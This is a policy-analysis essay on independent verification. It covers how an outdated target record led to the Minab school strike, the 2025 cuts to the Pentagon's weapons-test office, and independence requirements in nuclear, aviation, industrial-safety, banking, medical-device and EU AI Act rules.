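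Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes another chance to catch the error. Reviewers normally recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare new and old satellite images in detail. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for this in Minab. Reviewers who had the outdated record and did not compare images from different years would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

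Maven's part in the strike is harder to establish. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Albergotti's sources thought the base was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Less than two weeks after the strike, when the inquiry was at an early stage, the New York Times reported that investigators had considered AI and that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

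Maven may still have passed on the error without creating it. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that intelligence agencies build their target databases on the Maven Smart System, and that once analysts have added a building, it may go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike. If this happened with the Minab record, the software delivered an old mistake to planners much faster than a paper file would have.

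### Was it human error or the speed of the campaign?

Officials who blame human error can point to a similar mistake made without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA relied on outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three people. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff had too much to do.

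Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely than people to make the Minab error, since an internet search could have found the school, which had its own website and was active on social media. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was Project Maven's founding director, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

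Critics of the accelerated process point to pressure from commanders. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes Pentagon leaders pressing junior officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began. Short of time, analysts first updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other high-priority targets. They left many lower-priority records unchanged, including the one for Minab.

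Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Other former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

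The two explanations are compatible. People let the record go out of date, but a faster campaign made it more likely that someone would act on it. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. With only 100 strikes to plan, commanders could have filled the list with targets that analysts had recently checked. They might still have chosen the Minab base, because President Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, but analysts would have had a tenth as many records to update.

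The amount of checking was large but perhaps not impossible. If an analyst needed two hours to verify each target (an invented figure), the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 2,000 hours, or one 40-hour week for 50 people. The first month's 13,000 targets would have kept about 160 analysts busy full time for the month. The DIA and the agency that handles satellite images have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's commands. But if software speeds up strikes and not verification, commanders will need more analysts or will have to strike some targets unchecked.

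### What could close contact have caught?

Engineers sitting beside Central Command's planners would probably not have caught the outdated record. The software's developers had not written the record, and the planners saw no error to report because a wrong label looks the same on the screen as a right one. The people who knew for certain that the building was a school were the children, teachers and parents who used it, and these affected outsiders had no way to reach Palantir or Central Command.

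Engineers might have done more by working with different users. An engineer sitting with the analyst in 2019 could have asked where the note would go and discovered that the two systems were not connected. The Maven Smart System is good at combining separate sources, but Probasco reports that the project moved from intelligence analysis towards artillery, which caused friction between the two communities and took money that the intelligence side had planned to use. There is no evidence that this money would have repaired the target database, but the shift suggests that embedded engineers mostly solve the problems of the group they sit with.

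Engineers beside the commanders might also have seen them bypass the warnings. The engineers could then have changed the software to require a new check before anyone could approve a strike on an expired record. However, a developer whose customer is in a hurry has good reason not to add a step that slows the work. AECL, for example, had responded to complaints from the Therac-25's operators by making the machine quicker to use. Requiring the new check would need the support of someone whom the commander could not overrule.

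Independent vetting had a better chance of correcting the record, provided the reviewers judged the building for themselves. Several reviews had already failed to correct it, and reviewers who start from the label "naval facility" may see a walled compound as one. They would then tend to make the same mistakes as the analyst who wrote the label. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would produce false alarms, but it would not depend on the military's old records, and it could run on thousands of targets before a war.

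Fast repair could do little for the victims in Minab, because the error did nearly all its harm the first time it occurred. It could still protect people living near other targets with old records. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's sources said Central Command then let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although the material could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes.

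### Who reviewed the strike afterwards?

After a notable strike, DIA analysts would almost always examine all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen reported that by early July they had not begun to do so for Minab because nobody had ordered it. An American official said that a separate investigation, by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace this review. A good reason for this choice is that the DIA would have been examining a failure its own data had contributed to.

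But Central Command received the general's report in April and still had it in July. The investigator was independent of the command that carried out the strike, but that command controlled who could read the findings. The official attributed the delay to years-old failures that needed further examination. One of Cohen's sources thought the Pentagon was limiting the damage to its reputation. The previous year, a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. Reviewers who remember that may hesitate to report another unwelcome finding, even if their agency has the formal right to report it.

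The Pentagon expanded the system without waiting for the investigation. On 9 March, nine days after the strike, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record, an approved programme with its own place in the budget. Its long-term future had been unclear when Probasco wrote in 2024. Feinberg also gave the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office 30 days to take charge of the system. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system.

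The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimated about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Embedded engineers could get to know the soldiers of one corps and hear about a fault during the next exercise. They can't do that with 80,000 users, so more of the faults will have to be found in testing, but the Pentagon sharply cut its independent test office in 2025.

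## What is lost when a military's independent test office shrinks?

When a military shrinks its independent test office, it loses expert reports on new weapons that their buyers cannot edit or withhold. The Pentagon cut its office by more than half in 2025 to get weapons to troops faster. Auditors have since found that the office oversees less and that some of its staff work outside their expertise, but they have not found a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cut. The office's critics are right that one big test at the end of development suits software badly, which is a reason to test earlier and more often, and that would probably take more testers.

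### Why did Congress create the office?

In the early 1980s the US Army was buying an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York before it knew whether the gun worked. GAO's *Army's Acquisition of the Division Air Defense Gun* (1984) describes a programme that developed, tested and produced the gun simultaneously, so the first guns were arriving while much of the testing continued. The Army's own testers listed many deficiencies but did not analyse what would happen if soldiers received the gun with them uncorrected.

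In June 1983, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), Congress's audit agency, had raised a wider concern that officials gave test results too little weight when a weapon had high priority or influential supporters. The Pentagon's summaries for Congress also left out some test results and weaknesses. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* says that malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam had added to the pressure for reform. That September, Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which is also the name of the director's office). The Sergeant York gun became the office's first defining case. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) recounts that the gun failed badly in live tests and that the Pentagon cancelled it shortly after the new office judged it ineffective.

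The director's reporting line protects the office from the programmes it examines. The President appoints the director, the Senate confirms the choice, and the President must explain any removal to both houses of Congress. Under the U.S. Code, the director can give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without any other official's approval. The director also sends reports directly to Congress, so a general in charge of a weapon cannot suppress an unfavourable report.

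The law gave the office less financial independence. The Secretary of Defense, who answers for all the weapons programmes, could cut the office's budget or staff, although an individual programme could not. After the 2025 cuts, Congress required the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties.

### What does operational testing add?

Developmental testing checks whether a weapon meets its specifications, and the manufacturer may do it, often with prototypes. In operational testing, typical users try the weapon under realistic conditions, as they did in Maven's exercises. However, the law bars the manufacturer from taking part in operational testing, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. Each armed service has an agency that runs its operational tests. DOT&E oversees the test plans, checks whether the data support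 the conclusions and writes its own assessment.

A weapon can pass the first kind of test and fail the second. DOT&E (2015) gave the example of the P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft that could meet all its key requirements and still have significant shortfalls in its mission. The requirements described technical characteristics without tying them closely enough to the crew's job.

Operational testing therefore applies some of operators' knowledge before a weapon is used in war, where a fault would do more harm. Ukraine, by contrast, now lets a drone maker write its own specification and certify that its drones meet it.

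### What did the Pentagon cut in 2025?

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganisation of the Pentagon's independent test office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the military's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. Hegseth left the office with 30 civilian and 15 military posts, gave officials seven days to end contractor support, and promised to save more than $300 million a year. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*, a former official pointed out that the order did not say who had done the review or why 30 was the right number.

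News reports give very different figures for the size of the cut, mostly because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Before | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| People in the office, civilian and military (DefenseScoop) | 94 | 45 |
| Authorised civilian posts (Breaking Defense, citing GAO) | 126 | 30 |
| Authorised civilian posts, added up from GAO's breakdown by area | 89 | 30 |

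The 94 people were 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports nearly 100 lost posts, which is the drop from 126 civilian posts to 30 and includes 20 that were already vacant. One account therefore has 106 filled civilian posts and the other has 82 civilians. The difference may come from different dates, or from staff whom the armed services employed and lent to the office. The number of civilian posts later rose to 45, which happens to equal the original order's total for civilians and military staff combined.

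These figures exclude contractors, who did much of the technical work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) put their number at 100 to 200. If they are added to the 94 staff, the order cut the workforce by 77–85%, at least at first, though the office could ask for contractors again after 60 days.

### What did the auditors find a year later?

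GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, having previously ranged from 237 to 266. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. Military Times (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and that the office decided others no longer needed oversight.

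The shorter list did not make up for the lost staff. By GAO's breakdown, the office had about three programmes for each civilian post before the order, nearly six at the lowest staffing level, and about four after the partial recovery. The action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

Electronic warfare, which includes jamming, was one of the gaps in expertise. Losing specialists in this field is especially harmful because jamming has brought down many drones in Ukraine. An assessor who doesn't know how an enemy would jam a radio link may approve a test with no realistic jamming in it. That assessor would still be independent in the managerial sense but would add little to the checks the programme's own engineers had done.

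The office's action officers also lost access to the Pentagon's raw test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, stored the data under a contract, and work on that contract had stopped. The reorganisation also removed the office's senior civilian deputies. Their rank, roughly equal to that of a two-star general, gave them more standing with the officers who run weapons programmes.

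Fast-track programmes get the least attention. The *middle tier of acquisition* lets the services develop and field new equipment quickly by skipping steps in the usual process. In February 2026 the office's list included 15 of about 110 such efforts, or 14%, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid tests the law requires for other weapons. The 2025 order may not have caused this gap, because the law never explicitly told the office to oversee these programmes, but a smaller office is less likely to close it.

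GAO did not confirm any case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the old office would have caught. It is too early to expect one, since a weapon that left the list in 2025 may not see combat for years. Some of the harm may also stay hidden, because if nobody runs the test that would reveal a fault, there is no record to compare with what happens in battle. The action officers were concerned about such "undocumented" shortfalls.

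Outsiders now also have fewer of the office's reports to compare. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), lawmakers who oppose the cuts wrote that by 31 July the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, and that the office had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation affected testing.

### Was the old system worth keeping?

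The first argument for change is that testing can come too late. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) explains that planners set a weapon's requirements early, but the final operational test may come years later, when the enemy has new capabilities. A weapon that meets its requirements exactly can still fail, at a point when changing the design is slow and expensive. The board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended continuous testing and threat assessment throughout development.

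The F-35 fighter shows how late testing can make faults more expensive to fix. Its testers needed a simulator for combat scenarios that were too dangerous or costly to fly. The first attempt failed, and the manufacturer had produced more than 1,000 aircraft by the time a working version was ready. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert write in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the faults testers then found were correctable, but cost more to fix than they would have earlier. Schmidt and Guertin both used to direct the test office, so they had little reason to exaggerate the cost of late testing.

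Disagreements with the office can be expensive too. GAO found that resolving disputes over operational testing added hundreds of millions of dollars to the costs of two programmes, the F-35 and a Navy destroyer. The effects on cost and schedule were more limited in seven other programmes.

Software makes the timing problem worse because a team may release several new versions while an examiner is still writing about the first. Delay also harms soldiers, who have to fight without a better jammer or a faster targeting system while they wait for it. This is what Hegseth meant when he said the Pentagon would "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The services have their own operational testers, so DOT&E can look like a second layer of approval for work they have already checked. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thought that the office added value but was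 also "burdensome", and that scaling it back might make some sense.

Even the office accepts much of this criticism. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) called for greatly reducing, or even eliminating, the divisions between manufacturer, developmental and operational tests, so that testers find faults while they are cheap to fix. Project Maven's 90-day cycles gave soldiers a similar chance to try new versions before development ended.

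But the services' testers work inside organisations that want the weapon. They have some protection because they are separate from the office that manages each programme, though they still answer to the leaders of a service that may have spent years defending the weapon's budget. William LaPlante, who oversaw Pentagon purchasing under President Biden, doubted that the Air Force's test centre had the "clout" to get a problem fixed. He called DOT&E "the hammer" because the services know it will report poor testing to Congress. The Sergeant York programme fits this argument, since it continued even though the Army's testers had seen many of the weapon's faults.

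The argument about timing also does not require a smaller office. Testers have more work if they join every programme early and stay through each update. The Defense Science Board said its reforms would need a trained testing workforce. The Pentagon cut that workforce while the automated tools that might replace some of it were still immature, according to Schmidt and colleagues. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop thought the cuts might even slow programmes down. That could happen if a weapon still needs the office to approve its test plan and has to wait for one of the few remaining assessors.

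Some of the office's work was probably redundant, and a careful review could have removed it. It is harder to defend cutting most of the staff within weeks and analysing the workload a year later. GAO found that the office was still doing that analysis in June 2026.

### What does AI change?

AI strengthens the case for continuous testing, but it also gives independent testers more to do. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, concluded that the old sequence of developmental and then operational tests fails for AI. A deployed model will meet conditions missing from its training data, so developers have to keep retraining it. Testers must then check each new version under both old and new conditions. A model retrained to recognise tanks in snow, for example, may get worse at recognising them in sand.

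The number of tests can grow quickly. Suppose testers want to be 95% confident that a model makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1% of cases. They need 299 trials in a row without that error, because:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

If the developer updates the model every week and none of the earlier results still apply, the testers need about 15,500 trials a year. No air force could fly that many for one model, so most would have to be simulations. Some earlier results will usually carry over, but the testers have to find out which ones.

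Simulations can mislead, however. Josh Wallin, who wrote a report on testing military AI for the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), described how the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, built an AI pilot for dogfights that easily beat a human in simulation. DARPA then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot who could switch it off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* quotes Wallin as saying that many of the new manoeuvres that had excited the developers were "reasons that the test pilots would shut off the autonomy".

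Close contact would have helped here, because pilots could have told the developers much of this earlier. Wallin recommends involving operators from the start of both development and testing. But someone also has to decide whether a simulation is realistic enough to replace a flight, and a developer whose model does well in the simulation has a reason to say yes. The reorganisation eliminated the office's directorate whose work included emerging technologies.

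Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, expects updates to military AI within hours or days and doubts that each one can go back to a central test site during a war. He suggested training specialists to test AI inside combat units. They could check an update the same day, under the conditions their unit faced. But they would work for a commander who might badly want the update, so someone outside the unit would still need to check a sample of their decisions.

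## How do regulated industries separate building from checking?

Regulated industries usually let developers talk to users as much as they like, but require someone else to check the developers' work. The more harm a failure could do, the more separate the checker must be from the developers. The checker can often still work for the same company, though, and is then much less protected than the Pentagon's test director, whose protection comes from reporting directly to Congress. Regulators review some products themselves, but companies have to arrange most of the checking.

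### Who protects a checker from deadlines?

American rules for nuclear power plants deal most directly with pressure on the checker. Appendix B to the federal regulation 10 CFR Part 50 sets out 18 criteria for quality assurance, and Criterion I covers the people who inspect and audit safety-related work. Slides on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website (NRC, 2009) quote its main requirements. Inspectors and auditors need enough authority to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must also report to managers senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". This requirement still appeared in August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations.

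An inspector who finds a bad weld a week before a reactor is due to start should not depend on the manager responsible for the start date, though both can work for the same company. Criterion III also lets a designer's colleagues check a design if they did not produce it. The controls must be stricter for work that matters more to safety.

This is mainly managerial independence. It helps an inspector report a problem but not find one. An inspector who shares the designers' mistaken belief that a weld is sound will see no conflict between cost and safety, so the protection will make no difference.

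### How does independence grow with the danger?

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets objectives that a company has to demonstrate, such as that the code complies with its detailed requirements. For some objectives, the person who checks the work must not be its author. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, accepts the standard as a way to show that software is fit to fly. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, companies that use the standard should meet every objective for their software's level, which a separate safety assessment sets according to the worst effect a failure could have.

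| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30–33 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to some people on board | 69 | 18–21 |
| C | A much smaller safety margin | 62 | 5–8 |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a changed flight plan | 26 | 2–5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Published counts of the independent checks differ by three at each of the first four levels, and the higher figures come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. By either count, Level A software has only nine more objectives than Level C software, but 25 more of its objectives need an independent check. Much of the extra protection for the most dangerous software therefore comes from having a different person check the same things.

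*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US aviation regulator, sets out the 13 independent checks that Level B adds to Level C. They include checks of whether the requirements are accurate and consistent, whether the algorithms are accurate, and how much of the program the tests cover.

LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* summarises the official guidance, which allows the second person to have the same employer, and even the same boss, as the first. A suitable tool can also replace the second person. LDRA sells tools for such checks. The aim is to stop one misreading of a requirement from ending up in both the program and its tests. At the levels that require independence, programmers therefore cannot write the tests that compare their own code with its detailed requirements. They can still write tests for the broader requirements, which people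 usually develop together.

This is a limited form of technical independence. It might catch an error like CrowdStrike's, where the update and the program that checked it were based on the same wrong assumption. But Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that different authors can still make the same mistakes.

DO-178C also depends on decisions that people make before they apply it. Holloway and Graydon point out that a company can follow the standard and still correctly implement bad requirements. If the safety assessment sets the level too low, the software gets fewer independent checks than it should, so the choice of level needs a second opinion at least as much as the code does.

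Industrial safety rules define several levels of independence between the assessor and the project. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure in a chemical plant rises too high. Each safety function has a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4. A SIL 2 function that is rarely needed must fail less than once per 100 uses. At SIL 4, the limit is once per 10,000. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* explains that the highest SIL in a system determines how independent the assessor must be.

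| Highest SIL | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person outside the work being assessed |
| 2 | An independent person, or an independent department for harder cases |
| 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation for harder cases |
| 4 | An independent organisation |

A case is harder if the company has little experience with similar designs, or if the design is unusually complex or new. Many AI systems would meet at least one of these conditions, so by this logic a company deploying an unfamiliar kind of AI should choose a more independent assessor than it would for an ordinary controller.

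According to Omron, an "independent organisation" under the standard can be part of the same company if its management and resources are separate from those of the main development. A small company may need to hire an outsider even when the standard requires only an independent person.

These assessors have a wider task than the second person in aviation. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) explains that they judge whether the system meets its requirements and whether those requirements are complete, consistent and sufficient. They then recommend accepting the system, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it. An assessor could therefore object that a valve closes as specified but too slowly to prevent an explosion.

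But the assessment may not be very deep. In a university textbook chapter (*Functional Safety and IEC 61508*), Lundteigen estimates that one or two people typically prepare for a few days, then spend one or two days on the visit and interviews. They spot-check the main documents instead of reading all of them. The company may also choose and pay its assessor. Intertek (2026) offers both reviews that identify gaps early in a project and formal independent assessments for systems at SIL 3 and above. Early reviews can save a company from expensive mistakes, but an assessor that wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid an unwelcome verdict.

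### What replaced the 2011 guidance for American banks?

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much money they could lose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on such models (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve). Its central idea was *effective challenge*, in which objective and informed people analyse a model critically and can get it changed. Effective challenge depends on these reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A junior analyst who understands a model's flaws but cannot persuade anyone to fix them does not provide it.

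Under the 2011 guidance, the people who validated a model were generally not supposed to be responsible for building or using it, or to have a stake in whether it passed. Independence from users makes sense in a bank, because a trader whose limits depend on a risk model may want it approved as much as its developer does. Developers and users could still do some of the validation work, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically.

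On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance, as the OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies withdrew, including a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principle of effective challenge, under which reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to bring about changes. But the agencies now consider the rigour of a review more important than the bank's organisational structure. Evidence from British financial firms supports this view, since some of their approval boards had a formal place in the structure but rejected nothing all year. The drawback is that supervisors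 have to examine the review itself to judge its rigour, whereas they can see whom a reviewer reports to from an organisation chart.

Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from the new guidance, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve and the OCC had no such threshold in 2011, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

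The guidance covers conventional AI models but not generative AI or AI agents, because the agencies consider the latter "novel and rapidly evolving". Sullivan & Cromwell point out that banks must still manage the risks of these systems under the general expectations that apply to everything they do. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, but had not done so by July 2026, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*.

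Oddly, the guidance applies to a statistical model that scores loan applicants on 20 variables, but not to a generative AI agent that reads their documents and recommends whom to reject. The agent is probably harder to check. Excluding it may spare banks from rules that would soon be out of date, but for now each bank has to decide for itself how much independent review the agent needs.

Some principles in the guidance would suit the excluded systems well. It advises banks to look for assumptions, data and methods that several models share, because a flaw in one could affect all those models at once. Language models have this problem, as their correlated errors show. The guidance also advises banks to validate models they buy, even when the seller keeps the code secret. The operator then reviews the developer's work, as hospital physicists did with the Therac-25.

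### Must a medical device still have an independent design reviewer?

From 1997, 21 CFR 820.30(e) required American medical device manufacturers to hold formal design reviews that included at least one person not directly responsible for the stage under review. American rules no longer expressly require such a reviewer. Under the 1997 rule, the reviewer could work for the manufacturer, and even in the same department. If the rule had existed when a single programmer was writing the Therac-25's software, its manufacturer, AECL, would have had to bring somebody else into the reviews, but that person would not necessarily have read or understood the code.

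New quality rules that took effect on 2 February 2026 incorporate an international standard, ISO 13485. Its clause on design reviews calls for representatives of the departments involved and other specialists, but does not expressly require anyone from outside the stage under review. More generally, the standard requires senior managers to give the people who verify work affecting quality the independence and authority they need, and it bars internal auditors from auditing their own work.

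A manufacturer can meet these general duties by keeping its independent design reviewer, and many may do so because their procedures already include one. The FDA made the change to align its rules with a standard widely used abroad, so the change is not evidence that independent reviewers were useless. Still, a manufacturer under pressure to save time can now more easily argue that its own design team can do the review.

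The FDA's review before sale is a separate check that also depends on risk. The most dangerous devices generally need full approval, which requires evidence that they are safe and effective. For many moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer need only show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, as the Therac-25's manufacturer did.

### Which AI systems need an outside assessor in Europe?

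Under the EU's AI Act, the developers ("providers") of most high-risk AI systems may assess the systems themselves rather than use an outside assessor (a "notified body"). The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of certain regulated products or has one of the sensitive uses the Act lists.

An amendment to the Act called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

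| High-risk system | Who assesses it before use | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift | A notified body, if the rules for that product require one | 2 August 2028 |
| Biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
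| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams | The provider | 2 December 2027 |

Where the Act does call for a notified body, it requires more separation than the aviation or nuclear rules do. The notified body must be independent of the provider and must not have helped design, sell or use the system. It also must not give advice that could compromise its judgement. For some biometric systems meant for police or immigration authorities, a public authority fills this role.

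The Act makes little use of notified bodies at first because, according to its preamble, professional certifiers have experience mainly with product safety, and the listed uses carry different risks. An assessor who knows how to test a lift may not know how to test a hiring system for unfair rejections. An inexperienced outsider might approve a bad system and give it undeserved credibility.

But self-assessment is weakest where nobody else will notice the harm, as with the applicants left out in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation. A provider has little commercial reason to look for such harm. It must still manage risks and keep technical records, and authorities can inspect these later. For most of the listed uses, though, any independent review is likely to come after the system has begun to affect people.

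The Act therefore ties the independence of checking less closely to the severity of possible harm than aviation rules do. A wrongly refused loan or job can do a person serious and lasting harm, but whether a notified body must assess a system depends largely on the system's type and on which standards and product rules exist.

### Do these rules keep developers away from users?

Regulated industries rarely separate building from checking. The nuclear and aviation rules specify who may check a piece of work but don't restrict whom its author may talk to. The new banking guidance recommends that developers get practical advice from the people who will use a model, and suggests that the two groups may test it together. Business managers often ask useful questions when a model gives an unexpected result.

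Other rules make feedback compulsory. ISO 13485 requires device manufacturers to gather information after sale and to have a procedure for complaints. A working complaints procedure should make it harder for a manufacturer to assure a hospital, as AECL did, that no similar injuries have occurred elsewhere. The AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to monitor them and tell the provider about serious incidents, which the provider must normally report to the authorities within 15 days.

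Lundteigen explains that industrial companies have to record failures and use them to update their estimates of how reliable each safety function is. If a function turns out to be less reliable than its SIL requires, the company may have to replace equipment or test it more often. Independent assessors also return at intervals, for example every five years, to check what the company has done with the evidence from operators.

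Good feedback can change what a company has to build. If a device has a long, well-documented record of use, its manufacturer may be allowed to install it without a backup that would otherwise be required. Exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, suggests a record of 30 million hours of operation across at least ten applications. Lundteigen calculates that 1,000 devices would take 3.4 years to reach that total.

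An upgrade can make those records useless, which is a particular problem for developers who release new versions often. If a developer replaced its software every week and none of the earlier data still applied, it would need about 179,000 devices running continuously to collect 30 million hours on one version. A popular AI service could easily reach that number, but the hours are informative only if people notice and record the failures.

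Regulators have looked for ways to allow some changes without a full new review. The FDA, for example, can approve planned changes to medical AI in advance. The banking guidance lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validation is complete, and suggests limits on its use or closer monitoring until then.

### Is there evidence that the rules work?

Neither the existence of a rule nor a company's compliance with it shows that the rule works. In 2019 the 61508 Association, which helps companies apply the industrial standard, wrote that the purpose of independent assessments and how to carry them out were "poorly understood". The assessments had always been compulsory, so some companies were presumably paying for them without getting much benefit.

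Aviation has the best record. In 2012, Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* called the evidence that the standard's previous version had succeeded "quite strong". At the time, nobody had attributed a fatal accident on a commercial aircraft to a software error. Software had also helped prevent accidents, most clearly by warning pilots when they were about to fly into the ground. But in 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down.

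Even a perfect safety record would not show how much independent checks contributed to it. Airliners also have trained pilots and backup systems, investigators examine every serious accident, and software teams follow DO-178C's other rules, including those on requirements and testing. No airline flies a comparable fleet with software that wasn't independently checked, so there is nothing to compare the record with.

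Holloway and Graydon report that DO-178C's developers broadly agreed that nearly all its objectives were needed, but not on why. They agreed even less on why particular objectives belonged to particular levels. Experienced engineers may be right about what works without being able to explain it, but their choices don't show whether the 12 independent checks that Level A adds to Level B prevent many accidents or almost none.

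DO-178C already requires companies to document the results of their checks. If they also recorded which errors an independent checker found after the author had approved the work, they could count the errors caught this way at each level and compare that with the cost of the independent check. The count would miss errors that both people overlooked, though later faults in service would reveal some of them. Recording these errors would also be a useful model for the AI Act, whose high-risk duties will have no record to examine until December 2027 at the earliest.

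## Do reviewers find less when they grow close to those they review?

Reviewers who keep returning to the same place probably find a little less, but the evidence against letting a company choose and pay its own reviewer is stronger. Arguments about closeness often fail to separate who pays the reviewer, how long the reviewer has known the people under review, and how much access the reviewer has. An auditor who spends one day in a factory may falsify a report to keep the contract, while an inspector on a government salary may have known the factory's manager for years and have nothing to gain from leniency. Access generally helps both of them, although reviewers sometimes get it by becoming the developer's colleagues.

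### What happens when a company chooses and pays its auditor?

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report them to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Their sample was all 473 plants, mostly textile factories, that had to hire an auditor in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half of these plants to the new system.

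| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 per audit | A central fund, $900 per audit on average |
| Who rechecked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from $700 to $1,050 depending on accuracy |

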